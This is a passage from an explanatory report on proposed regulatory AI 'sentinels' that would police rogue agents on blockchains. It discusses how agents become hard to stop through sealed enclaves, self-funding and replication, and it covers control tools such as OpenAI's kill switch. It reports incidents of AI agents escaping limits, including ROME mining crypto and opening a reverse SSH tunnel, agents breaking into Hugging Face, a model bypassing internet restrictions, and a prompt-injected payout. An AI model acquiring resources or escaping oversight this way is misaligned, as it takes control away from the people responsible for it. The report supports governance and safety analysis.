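# Regulatory AI Sentinels Against Rogue Agents on Blockchains: Feasibility, Arms Race and Accountability

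## What is a regulatory AI sentinel?

A regulatory AI sentinel is a proposed AI system that would police AI agents for a public authority and act against them before a person had reviewed the decision. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out actions through tools, which here include a cryptocurrency wallet. No authority appears to run a sentinel today, so this section uses an invented example.

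Suppose a lending program on a blockchain holds $40 million from depositors and lends it out against collateral. One night, an agent with its own wallet finds an error in how the program values collateral. In a single transaction, the agent posts almost worthless tokens and borrows the entire pool. A sentinel monitoring the network detects the outflow and classifies the agent as rogue. Within seconds, it has the company that issued the stolen tokens freeze them at the agent's address, and the regulator's staff learn of this the next morning.

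### Blockchains, wallets and agents

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers each keep a copy of. A transaction is an instruction to change the ledger by moving coins or running a program. The network gathers transactions into batches called blocks and adds the blocks one at a time, every few seconds on faster networks. Validators are the computers that check transactions and help decide which ones enter the next block. Much of the writing on agents concerns Ethereum, which has thousands of validators in many countries (Hu and Rong, 2026, *Sovereign Agents*). No single validator can rewrite or halt a program that the network is running.

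Each user's address on such a ledger has a private key, a very long random number. The network accepts a payment from that address only if it carries a digital signature produced with the key, so whoever holds the key controls the money. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys and signs with them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several features of cryptocurrency as directly relevant to AI, including that transfers are irreversible, that anyone can create accounts and move funds without registration or identification, and that users can program the rules of settlement. A program can hold a private key as easily as a person can. If nobody else has a copy, the program controls the money, regardless of who a court decides owns it.

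The lending service in the example is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs as written, including any mistakes, when a transaction calls it. Hu and Rong note in *Sovereign Agents* that unless the developers built in a way to change or stop the contract, no single party can do so afterwards, including the developers. Blockchain designers want this resistance to interference. Allen and colleagues point out that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, and that blockchains should in principle stay open to their users even when an adversary controls some of the validators.

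The agent's model runs outside the blockchain. One developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study of people who build such agents, said that AI agents cannot run on a blockchain and that the only workable solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. It can also produce a cryptographic proof that the code inside matches a known fingerprint, which lets outsiders confirm what program is running without seeing its contents. If an agent keeps its private key in a TEE, the company that hosts it cannot access its money. The technology is already fairly common. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing is used to build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

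An agent still needs someone to supply the processor. On decentralised compute markets such as Akash, io.net and Phala, anyone can offer computing power or buy it with cryptocurrency, and a protocol matches the two sides without a contract between them. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, treat combining such a market with TEEs as the most extreme arrangement, because the machines' owners cannot observe what they are hosting. A sentinel could follow what an agent does with its money, since the large blockchains are public, but it could not see the reasoning behind those transactions.

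A rogue agent is one that acts outside what the law or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) allows. Someone may have built it to steal, or taken over an agent that started out lawful. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described a takeover on Spore.fun, an experimental platform where agents spawn other agents. Strangers flooded one agent's social-media feed with posts about a token until the agent's memory recorded the token as its own. An agent may also arrive at harmful conduct without any interference. The transaction that empties a lending contract can look identical in all three cases, although the person behind the agent is a thief in the first, a victim in the second and perhaps merely careless in the third.

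### The four elements of the proposal

A sentinel in the full sense acts for a public authority, matches the capabilities of the agents it polices, acts in real time, and acts without human review. Human review here means that a person decides whether to allow an intervention before it takes effect.

A sentinel differs from a security product in that it acts for a public authority. The owners of a lending service can attach whatever alarms they like to their own contract, but freezing a stranger's assets ordinarily takes a legal power that private firms do not have.

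The requirement to match rogue agents' capabilities is the vaguest part of the proposal. On a weak reading, the sentinel needs the same kinds of tools: a wallet, money for transaction fees, and the ability to read and write contract code. On a strong reading, it must be at least as good as any rogue agent at finding and exploiting flaws. That standard changes with every new model, and meeting it would make the sentinel itself dangerous to own.

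Speed and the absence of human review are separate properties. An overnight program that closes suspicious accounts is slow but acts without review, while a fast system can wait for a duty officer's approval if the threat unfolds over hours. "Real time" on a blockchain means acting before the agent's next useful move, which in the invented case leaves no time for the officer to approve the action. People would not decide the individual case, but they would write the sentinel's rules in advance, and they could examine its actions later and reverse those that are reversible.

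### Where the idea comes from

The origin of this exact proposal is not established. The obvious candidate is a series of papers by Botao Amber Hu, a computing researcher at Oxford, and Helena Rong of NYU Shanghai, but those papers suggest a different remedy.

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, supplied the diagnosis. Hu's abstract of that paper describes decentralised AI as "unstoppable in the wild" and asks how anyone might address the regulatory challenges, without mentioning an AI enforcer. *Trustless Autonomy* summarises the paper's case as four "invalidities" in existing law:

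- Territorial: agents operate on borderless networks, so no one nation's laws fully apply to them.
- Technical: the architecture resists control from outside.
- Enforcement: regulators may identify and punish the people who launched a rogue agent and still be unable to stop the agent.
- Accountability: an agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

If punishing the humans does not stop the machine, one might want a sentinel that can act on the machine directly. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and his co-authors instead favour governance by protocol, in which the rules are built into the technical systems that agents have to use. For example, a registry could give every agent an identity and a reputation, so that a compute market could restrict or expel agents with a bad record. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong raise the possibility of "targeted intervention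 under carefully specified conditions", but leave it as a question for research. They also ask how to allow it without bringing back the trusted intermediaries that decentralisation was meant to remove.

Hu and Rong's later paper with the nearly identical title, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, firmly favours governing agents through protocol rules. It distinguishes an accountability gap, where there is no identifiable person to hold responsible, from an incapacitation gap, where there is such a person but they cannot change or stop the system. For the incapacitation gap, Hu and Rong discuss ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for paying agents that blocks payment until an evaluator has attested to the work. This is close to the opposite of a sentinel, which would leave the infrastructure as it is and pursue offenders. Hu and Rong concede that such standards bind only the agents that enter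 the protocol and that others can move to more permissive chains, so supporters of sentinels could fairly begin their case there.

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer et al., 2024), an older proposal, comes somewhat closer to a sentinel. It describes an on-chain registry that would sort agents into risk classes in real time and check their compliance automatically. However, the registry would belong to a decentralised community, and the proposal is essentially a licensing system.

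### A regulator with agents of its own

The most developed design for AI supervision by a regulator comes from conventional finance. Banks follow model-risk rules that assume a stable model, which the bank validates once and then reviews from time to time. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that this assumption fails for trading systems that keep learning and react to one another. The paper therefore divides oversight into "regulatory blocks", some of them simple hard-coded rules and others full AI agents, and arranges them in four layers.

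In the lowest layer, modules beside each model enforce limits on its behaviour within milliseconds. Above them, firm-level blocks check each model against the law of the relevant jurisdiction and the firm's own policies. The firm hosts both of these layers. Regulators host the next layer, where agents analyse anonymised data from many institutions for patterns that no single firm could detect, such as collusion or a financial crime with several parties. Independent auditors run the last layer. The blocks are modular, so when the law changes, a block can be replaced without changing the model underneath. Kurshan and colleagues deliberately distribute the blocks among many parties, because an attacker who captured a single central supervisor would control the whole system. In their case study, trading agents drift into spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of filling them in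 order to move the price, and the layered controls quarantine the behaviour in real time.

This design has much of what a sentinel needs. It includes a public authority with its own agents, and Kurshan and colleagues want the blocks to evolve as fast as the models they police, which is a version of matching capabilities. But the firms' modules carry out the millisecond enforcement, while the regulator's agents mainly monitor. Kurshan and colleagues would also reduce the system's autonomy in high-risk or adversarial settings, leaving it subject to human approval, fixed rules or supervisory control. A sentinel is supposed to act without approval in those same settings.

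A more basic obstacle to using the design on blockchains is that it depends on a regulated firm. A bank can install the modules and send the data, and it has a reason to because it could lose its licence. The agent in the invented case has no compliance department to do this work.

### Other proposals of the same family

Several other schemes resemble a sentinel in name or function. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a monitoring layer for systems in which many agents exchange messages, and evaluates a prototype. It argues for a separate layer because each agent has access only to its own part of the conversation, so only a monitor that can read the whole conversation can detect collusion. Holistic AI advertises a related commercial product on its *GUARDIAN AGENTS* page, software that observes a customer's AI agents and intervenes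 in real time, though these are the vendor's claims about its own product.

Two proposals deal with agents that belong to somebody else. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2025) call for extending existing fraud-detection systems to harmful behaviour by agents on blockchains. They also call for guardrails such as spending limits and wallets that need a second signature from a human or a more trusted agent. The online essay *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* proposes a far more military approach, in which "Hunter AIs" patrol the internet and neutralise swarms of rogue agents, under a joint command of corporate engineers and federal units.

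One small prototype does operate on a blockchain. Chainlink's *All projects* page, a list of hackathon entries, includes a tool called Sentinel. Before an agent's transaction goes ahead, several computers each ask a language model to score its risk from 0 to 100, and a smart contract approves or blocks the transaction on the agreed score. (*THE SENTINEL SYSTEM* (2026), a preprint without peer review on global oversight of advanced AI, shares the name and the ambition of real-time oversight, but it is a framework for AI in general.)

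| Proposal | Operator | Where it works | Powers | Human role | Elements it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Agents | The agent system's own security layer | Messages between agents | Flag, clean or block a message | Reviews the cases that the system escalates | Public authority; matched capabilities; full independence of human review |
| Guardian agents (Holistic AI) | The company that buys them | That company's cloud services and servers | Observe, evaluate, intervene | The company sets the policies | Public authority; matched capabilities |
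| Regulator-hosted agents (Kurshan and colleagues) | Financial regulators | Anonymised data from many firms | Detect sector-wide patterns | Approval in high-risk settings | Real-time action of their own; absence of human review |
| "Hunter AIs" (*The AI Kill Switch is Dead*) | Companies and federal units together | The open internet | Find and neutralise rogue swarms | Joint command; approval of single strikes uncertain | Purely public control; a clear absence of human review |
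| Wider fraud detection (Marino and Juels) | Existing fraud-detection systems | Blockchains | Detect harmful agent behaviour | Human signatures as a separate guardrail | Public authority; matched capabilities; intervention without review |
| Hackathon "Sentinel" (Chainlink) | A network of independent computers | A smart contract that holds the agent's funds | Approve or block a transaction | None at the moment of decision | Public authority; matched capabilities |

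The hackathon tool shows that automatic blocking without human review is not hard to build when the agent's owner has agreed to it and has put the money where the contract can hold it back. Guardian agents also depend on consent, since a company installs them over its own software. A regulatory sentinel would have to disable agents whose owners have agreed to nothing. The "Hunter AIs" are the only entry in the table meant to do this, and they have the least engineering behind them.

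## Are there agents on blockchains that no one can stop?

There are probably no agents on blockchains yet that literally no one can stop. Some agents hold their own money and pay for their own computing, and developers have locked themselves out of at least one agent's accounts for a time. But the best-documented experiment, Spore.fun, had a kill switch, and its agents needed a social-media platform, a hosting network and a steady supply of buyers for their tokens.

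### What makes an agent hard to stop

An ordinary chatbot is easy to switch off because one company owns the model and runs the servers. An agent becomes harder to stop as it relies on more things that no single company controls.

An agent needs a model, and the provider of a closed model can cancel the agent's account. Anyone can download the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. Hu and Rong note in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that users publish modified versions within days of a release. The agent does not have to run the model itself. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency and does not ask customers to open an account.

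The agent also needs a machine to run on. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but an agent that can pay a decentralised compute market can switch to another supplier. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also prevents the supplier from accessing the agent inside it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that used this protection. An Intel enclave generated and held the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet, so the paper concludes that no developer could act as the agent during the run. The lockout was temporary because the design included a timed-release recovery window. The owner of a machine with a TEE can still unplug it, so an agent needs a copy of itself elsewhere to survive that.

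Finally, the agent needs money. An agent that earns its own money has no sponsor who can cut off its budget. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, observe that such an agent halts when its wallet is empty but does not die in the usual sense, because anyone can revive it decades later by sending it funds.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong call the combined effect "infrastructural hardness", meaning how strongly the underlying systems resist collapse, or intervention and termination by any one party. Hardness increases when many independent machines do the computing, when only the agent controls its keys, when nobody can change the code after deployment, and when the agent has enough money to keep running if it loses a provider. It also increases when changing the system's rules requires wide agreement, or when earlier design choices make later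 changes difficult. Hardness doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is, so the same agent has low hardness on a company's cloud and high hardness in a TEE on a large blockchain.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent built on many layers is vulnerable to a failure in any of them. A sealed enclave therefore adds little protection if the agent earns its money on a website that can ban it.

Hu and Rong's accountability gap (nobody identifiable to hold responsible) and incapacitation gap (a known person who cannot stop the system) can occur separately. If an anonymous user runs an agent on a rented server, the hosting company can still turn it off. Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison, but it is not an AI agent. A court can order a known operator with a working off switch to use it, so the case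 for a sentinel is strongest where there is an incapacitation gap.

### Spore.fun

The strongest evidence comes from Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team behind the Phala computing network launched in December 2024. Each agent was a program built on a language model and running in a TEE on Phala's network. Once launched, it issued a meme coin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate on, and began posting on X to attract buyers. It paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the total value of its token reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software created a wallet and a token for the child and copied the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted. An agent that failed to reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

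Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, collected 17,214 posts by the original agent between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed the core developers twice. They found that the reproductive cycle worked as designed. The second generation had two agents, called Adam and Eve, and the next three had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were gone. The original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million in total.

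The agents needed a lot of human help to get that far. Other traders' bots watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought up each new agent's token in the same block as its launch, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers hastily wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one the bots had affected least. When legitimate users complained about that too, the developers switched to randomised launches. People were repairing the process from one generation to the next, although the project's motto was that only AI may create AI.

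Some of the agents' behaviour did change without anyone editing it. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam's account was rejecting any "human-interaction features" for its descendants, while Eve's welcomed suggestions from the community. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models, and they warn against reading intentions into it. A regulator who inspected the code at launch would have found no difference between the two agents.

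Hu and Rong's papers conflict on whether anyone could have shut these agents down. In both of their 2026 papers, they state that even the original developers cannot terminate a Spore.fun agent. In their 2025 case study, however, they report that the developers had a kill switch and could use it on any agent at will. The case study deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with the developers, and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites it as the source for Spore.fun. The developers may have removed the switch since then, but that would need evidence.

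X could also restrict the agents. It capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and in April 2025 adopted a policy that let it suspend bots it considered manipulative. Hu and Rong conclude that sealing the computation does not protect an agent from such gatekeepers. The usual example of an unstoppable agent had named developers who could switch it off, so it does not clearly show either gap. But it is a fair example of an agent that can run for months without daily human direction.

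### Other agents with wallets

The remaining on-chain cases are less independent. Truth Terminal, which the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art, ran an account on X and persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. A meme coin associated with it peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* places it below Spore.fun because X could have suspended the account at any time. Freysa controlled a prize fund that people tried to win by persuading it to pay out. They could not override its decisions any other way, but its authority covered only the prize.

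An agent that can be stopped can still cause a permanent loss, because switching it off does not reverse the payments it has already made. Marino and Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of Ethereum's currency after the attacker slipped a command into its input.

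### Agents that left their bounds

Evidence that capable agents break out of the limits set for them comes from outside blockchains. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had a known operator, OpenAI, which moved to contain them.

A smaller incident, which the press reported in March 2026, did involve cryptocurrency. Research teams affiliated with Alibaba were training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes a training system that runs each task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent diverted processors from its own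 training to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that can let an outside computer in.

The researchers at first took this for an ordinary break-in. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes them saying the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction", and Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* adds that it recurred in several training runs with no clear pattern. ROME is decent evidence that an agent can start acquiring resources without being told to. It does little to show that such an agent can't be stopped, since its developers were still training it and their security alarms caught it.

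### Copying to other machines

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down, whether or not they hold wallets and social-media accounts. They write that someone could deploy such an agent deliberately, or that an agent built to provide a service could escape its sandbox and replicate. They present this as an emerging threat and do not name a confirmed case.

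To defeat a shutdown, a model would have to copy itself to somebody else's machine. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which existing models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine, but whoever controls that machine can turn off both copies. The results for copying to other machines are weaker. Black and colleagues divided that process into smaller tasks. Models succeeded at many of them, including renting servers from cloud providers and writing self-spreading programs, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

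I would not lean hard on that failure.

That result dates from 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable. An agent could also, in principle, avoid the identity check by buying computing from a service that accepts cryptocurrency and does not require an account. It is not yet known whether a current model could complete the whole process using such services.

### Paying its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of independence, which help show how far existing agents have come.

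| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the host or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Buy new machines and restart itself there | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
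| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own code and strategy as conditions change | Nothing that a single party can do alone |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. Level 3 also requires the agent to copy itself faster than its copies are removed, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$, where each $\lambda$ is a rate. Meeting this condition protects the agent best if defenders remove copies one at a time, but copies that all use the same model provider or post on the same platform can disappear together.

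The original Spore.fun agent probably reached level 2 while its token was in demand. Its descendants did not reach level 3, because they ran on the same network as their parent and died faster than they reproduced. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists, and note that most existing decentralised agents rely on a single source of income, usually a meme coin.

Agents have not earned much more from honest work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. They also cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One model's maker advertises running costs of about a dollar an hour, so running it nonstop for a week would cost about $168, not counting tools or servers. Qu and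 colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow niche, or only some of the time, and that costs are falling. That seems right, and the freelance result is old enough that current agents may do much better.

Even a profitable agent may have a developer who can stop it. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements that give them a share of the income, such as a wallet held jointly with the agent. A developer who can empty that wallet can cut off the money the agent needs to run, so the first agents to make substantial money may well have developers whom a court could order to do so.

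Exchanges have less power to stop an agent. They can refuse to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but Marino and Juels point out that it could use exchanges with lax identity checks. An agent that buys its computing directly with cryptocurrency may not need to convert anything. With an open-weight model and several hosts, it could also survive the loss of any single supplier. It would still need customers or speculators, and the thirteen descendants on Spore.fun ran out of those within five months.

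## Why would a sentinel act without human review?

The main argument for letting a sentinel act without human review is speed. An agent can steal money and start hiding it before an official finishes reading the alert, so a regulator that waits for approval may find the money gone. How often that happens depends on the stage of the theft, and at the fastest stage even a sentinel would be too late.

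### Three ways to involve a person

Engineers often distinguish between having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. In the first and most cautious arrangement, the sentinel detects the agent and proposes a freeze, but an official must approve each act. In the second, the sentinel acts on its own while an official watches and can halt it. In the third, staff read the log only afterwards and undo what they can.

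What an official watching the sentinel can do depends on how quickly an intervention takes effect. A sentinel could delay every freeze by ten minutes to give the official time to cancel it, but the agent would have the same ten minutes to move the money. If the freeze takes effect in the next block, the official can only reverse it afterward. Watching therefore gives the official real control only over reversible acts.

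### The argument from speed

TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* concludes that defences have to run at a speed comparable to a rogue agent's, with automatic containment once the agent crosses a preset threshold. TRM Labs sells blockchain-tracing tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The paper describes an AI wallet manager that someone has hijacked or set up badly. The agent could split the money among dozens of addresses, exchange it for other assets and send it to other blockchains before its human operator noticed. Criminals could already do all this with scripts or by hand, but an agent can also choose its route as it goes, according to where it can trade large sums without moving the price.

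*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) makes a similar case about hacking in general. It argues that European rules assume human operators and static software, and so are poorly suited to systems that act at machine speed. Its main example is an intrusion campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which its Claude model did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The campaign compressed months of skilled labour into a few days, but a few days is still enough time for an official to approve an intervention. "Machine speed" can mean anything from milliseconds to days, and only the fastest actions rule out human review.

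Another argument for acting without human review is that agents could set off more alerts than people can check. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled them, with nearly ninety agents each on average. If a similar number of agents held wallets and one in a thousand set off an alert each day, reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take 125 hours a day, or about sixteen people working eight-hour shifts. A financial regulator could afford that. If one agent in ten set off an alert, the regulator would need more than 1,500 people. Volume is a good reason to automate the sorting of alerts, but whether it also rules out human approval depends on how many alerts remain after sorting.

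### Counting in blocks

Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. An official who answers an alert in five minutes, which would be quick for someone who has to read the evidence, responds about 25 blocks after the alert. Solana, which hosted the Spore.fun tokens, aims for a block about every 0.4 seconds, so the same delay there would be about 750 blocks.

Validators can still drop a new block from the ledger. The block reaches finality when they could drop it only if a large share of them broke the rules and lost money they had staked. On Ethereum this normally takes about 13 minutes. Solana's original voting scheme took about 13 seconds, and Solana's designers intend its replacement, Alpenglow, to cut that to about 150 milliseconds.

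In practice, an official can't use those 13 minutes to cancel a theft on Ethereum, because validators don't discard blocks for containing a crime and officials have no direct way to make them. The delay is more useful for slowing the thief down. Many exchanges and bridges (services that move value between blockchains) wait for some degree of finality before they credit a deposit, so money leaving Ethereum may have to sit for several minutes. Other bridges accept the risk of paying out sooner, and an agent trying to move money quickly would pick one of those.

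### A theft from start to finish

In the invented case of the lending program, the agent uses one transaction to post worthless collateral and borrow $40 million, which empties the pool. A blockchain executes a transaction as a single unit, so either every step takes effect or none does, and nobody else's transaction can run in the middle.

Once the theft has started, even a sentinel with perfect judgement and instant reactions can no more stop it than a human official could. Speed is a reason to act without human review in the short periods just before and just after the theft.

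| Stage | Time available on Ethereum | Can a person review the intervention first? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write the sentinel's rules | Weeks or months | Yes, at no cost in speed |
| The agent funds a wallet and tests its attack | Minutes to days, sometimes none | Possible, if something gives the agent away |
| The transaction waits to enter a block | Usually seconds | Impossible |
| The transaction runs | None | Impossible, and too late for a sentinel |
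| The agent first moves or exchanges the money | Seconds to minutes | Usually impossible |
| The agent launders the money | Minutes to days | Possible, but each delay may lose some of it |
| A hold has stopped the money | As long as the hold lasts | Yes, at no cost to recovery |

A sentinel can't always see a transaction during the waiting stage. Pending transactions normally sit in a public queue, but an agent can bypass it by sending its transaction privately to one of the firms that assemble blocks.

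Automatic action is most useful just after the theft. Suppose the agent has stolen tokens that their issuer can freeze. It will try to exchange them quickly for ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer. If it does so in the third block after the theft, an automatic freeze in the first block saves the money, but an official's freeze in the twenty-fifth block comes too late. A well-prepared agent would make the exchange inside the original transaction, leaving the sentinel nothing to freeze. That is harder with $40 million than with $40,000. Selling so many tokens at once would sharply lower the price the agent receives, so larger sums tend to take longer to hide.

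### Bybit

The largest cryptocurrency theft of 2025 shows how long that can take. On 21 February, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. This was about half of the $2.87 billion that TRM Labs counts as stolen in nearly 150 hacks that year. The thieves were people, and nobody has shown that an AI agent took part.

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. By then, it said, the thieves had converted some of the assets to Bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that just under 4% of the money was frozen, about 28% had become untraceable, and investigators could still follow the rest.

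TRM Labs writes that the speed at which the money moved "materially shaped" what investigators could recover. Speed surely mattered in the first hours, when the thieves swapped tokens, which an issuer might have frozen, for ether. It explains much less of what followed, because investigators could see most of the money for weeks, thousands of times longer than an official needs to approve a freeze. Much of it was in currencies that nobody can freeze or passed through services that would not cooperate, and a sentinel that decided in a second would have faced the same obstacles.

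The Bybit theft is also a reason not to rely too heavily on human approval. Bybit required several people to sign any transfer out of the affected wallet, but the attackers had tampered with the web page where the signers checked transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer and approved one that handed over control of the wallet. An official reviewing a sentinel's proposed freeze would also depend on what the screen showed, and would have less time to question it.

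### How long a stop order takes

Carrying out a decision to intervene adds to the delay of making it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, an announcement from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the research jobs running the company's models. The system, which operates inside a single company, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a researcher has Control Room mark the number as terminated, and the software then rejects the job's requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request. The delay of up to 35 seconds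 comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent answers so that the software doesn't have to check every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The stop does not require the job to shut itself down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's code may keep running after the stop order, but can get nothing more from the model through that system. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts.

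Thirty-five seconds is nearly three Ethereum blocks, or almost ninety on Solana. OpenAI takes that long even though it runs the infrastructure and can require permission for every job. A sentinel would have to send its order to other organisations, such as a token issuer or a compute market, and each might want to check that the order was genuine. Automating the regulator's decision would save little time if the recipient then sent the order to its legal department.

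An incident two months earlier shows how much longer the human part can take. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions in September and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", in OpenAI's words. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, enough time for about 750 Ethereum blocks.

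In this case the automatic stop failed, and a person eventually ended the run. Supporters of sentinels could cite the incident as proof that human review adds hours of delay, but the delay seems to have come from an unclear division of labour, in which the reviewer had seen the alert and the machine was supposed to have dealt with it. A regulator that has officials watch a sentinel would need to decide in advance who acts when the automatic part does nothing.

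### What speed can justify

The need for speed can justify a sentinel placing a brief hold on money without human review, but any case for automatically confiscating the money or destroying an agent needs some other ground. If money will be out of reach in thirty seconds and an official needs five minutes, only an automatic hold can stop it in time. The official can then take an hour over the next decision without losing any of the money. Confiscating it in the first minute would recover no more than a court could the following month, and if the sentinel is wrong, a lawful user loses everything instead of an hour's access.

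TRM Labs comes close to this position. It wants automated containment, but it also lists asset freezes among the decisions that "require deliberate review", and containing stolen money on a blockchain usually means freezing it. These demands are consistent only if a short automatic hold counts as a different act from a lasting freeze, and a person decides whether the hold becomes a freeze.

OpenAI already uses that division of labour with its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the session by itself and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. A user who has chosen the product will accept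 an occasional wrong pause more readily than a stranger will accept a regulator wrongly freezing their money.

A sentinel's hold should expire automatically unless an official confirms it. A one-hour hold would last 300 Ethereum blocks, twelve times the five minutes an official needs to review it. Without an expiry, a hold lasts until someone objects, so it becomes a seizure whenever staff are too busy to review it. Expiry does not prevent an official from confirming every hold without looking.

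A hold can also do damage that lifting it does not repair. Someone who has borrowed against cryptocurrency may need to add collateral within minutes when prices fall, or the lending program will sell their existing collateral. If a sentinel has frozen their wallet, they cannot add more in time and will lose the collateral even if the wallet is later unfrozen. Pausing the whole lending program would lock up every depositor's funds along with the thief's. A regulator could limit the harm by holding only the suspect sum and compensating people for mistakes, but the hold would still not be fully reversible.

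The need to act quickly is greatest when nobody can freeze the agent's money, or when the agent is copying itself to new machines. Even then, suspending a copy stops it spreading just as well as deleting it does, and a host can usually preserve a suspended program for an official to examine. The exception is an agent in a trusted execution environment whose private key exists only in sealed memory. Cutting the power would erase the key, and nobody could then move the money, including the victims' money. Shutting down that machine is as final as a seizure, so an official should approve it first, even if the agent gains a few minutes.

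## What could a sentinel do to an agent on a blockchain?

A sentinel would have no general power over a blockchain. The large public networks have no command that lets an outsider freeze any address or stop any program. A sentinel could use powers that people or contracts had granted it, such as the power to pause a lending program. Otherwise it could do only what any user can do, such as paying a higher fee to get a transaction in first. Its power over an agent would therefore depend on which assets the agent held, which contracts the agent used and which network the agent had chosen.

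Most of the interventions covered here followed one theft. On 3 November 2025, a thief exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, and took about $94.8 million. Over the following weeks, one group paused contracts, another froze addresses, a third destroyed the thief's tokens and reissued them, and one blockchain's records were rewritten. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, include these responses in a collection of 705 incidents since 2016. They judge that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them, with combined losses of $9.6 billion, but such a power was used in only 130.

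### Pausing a contract

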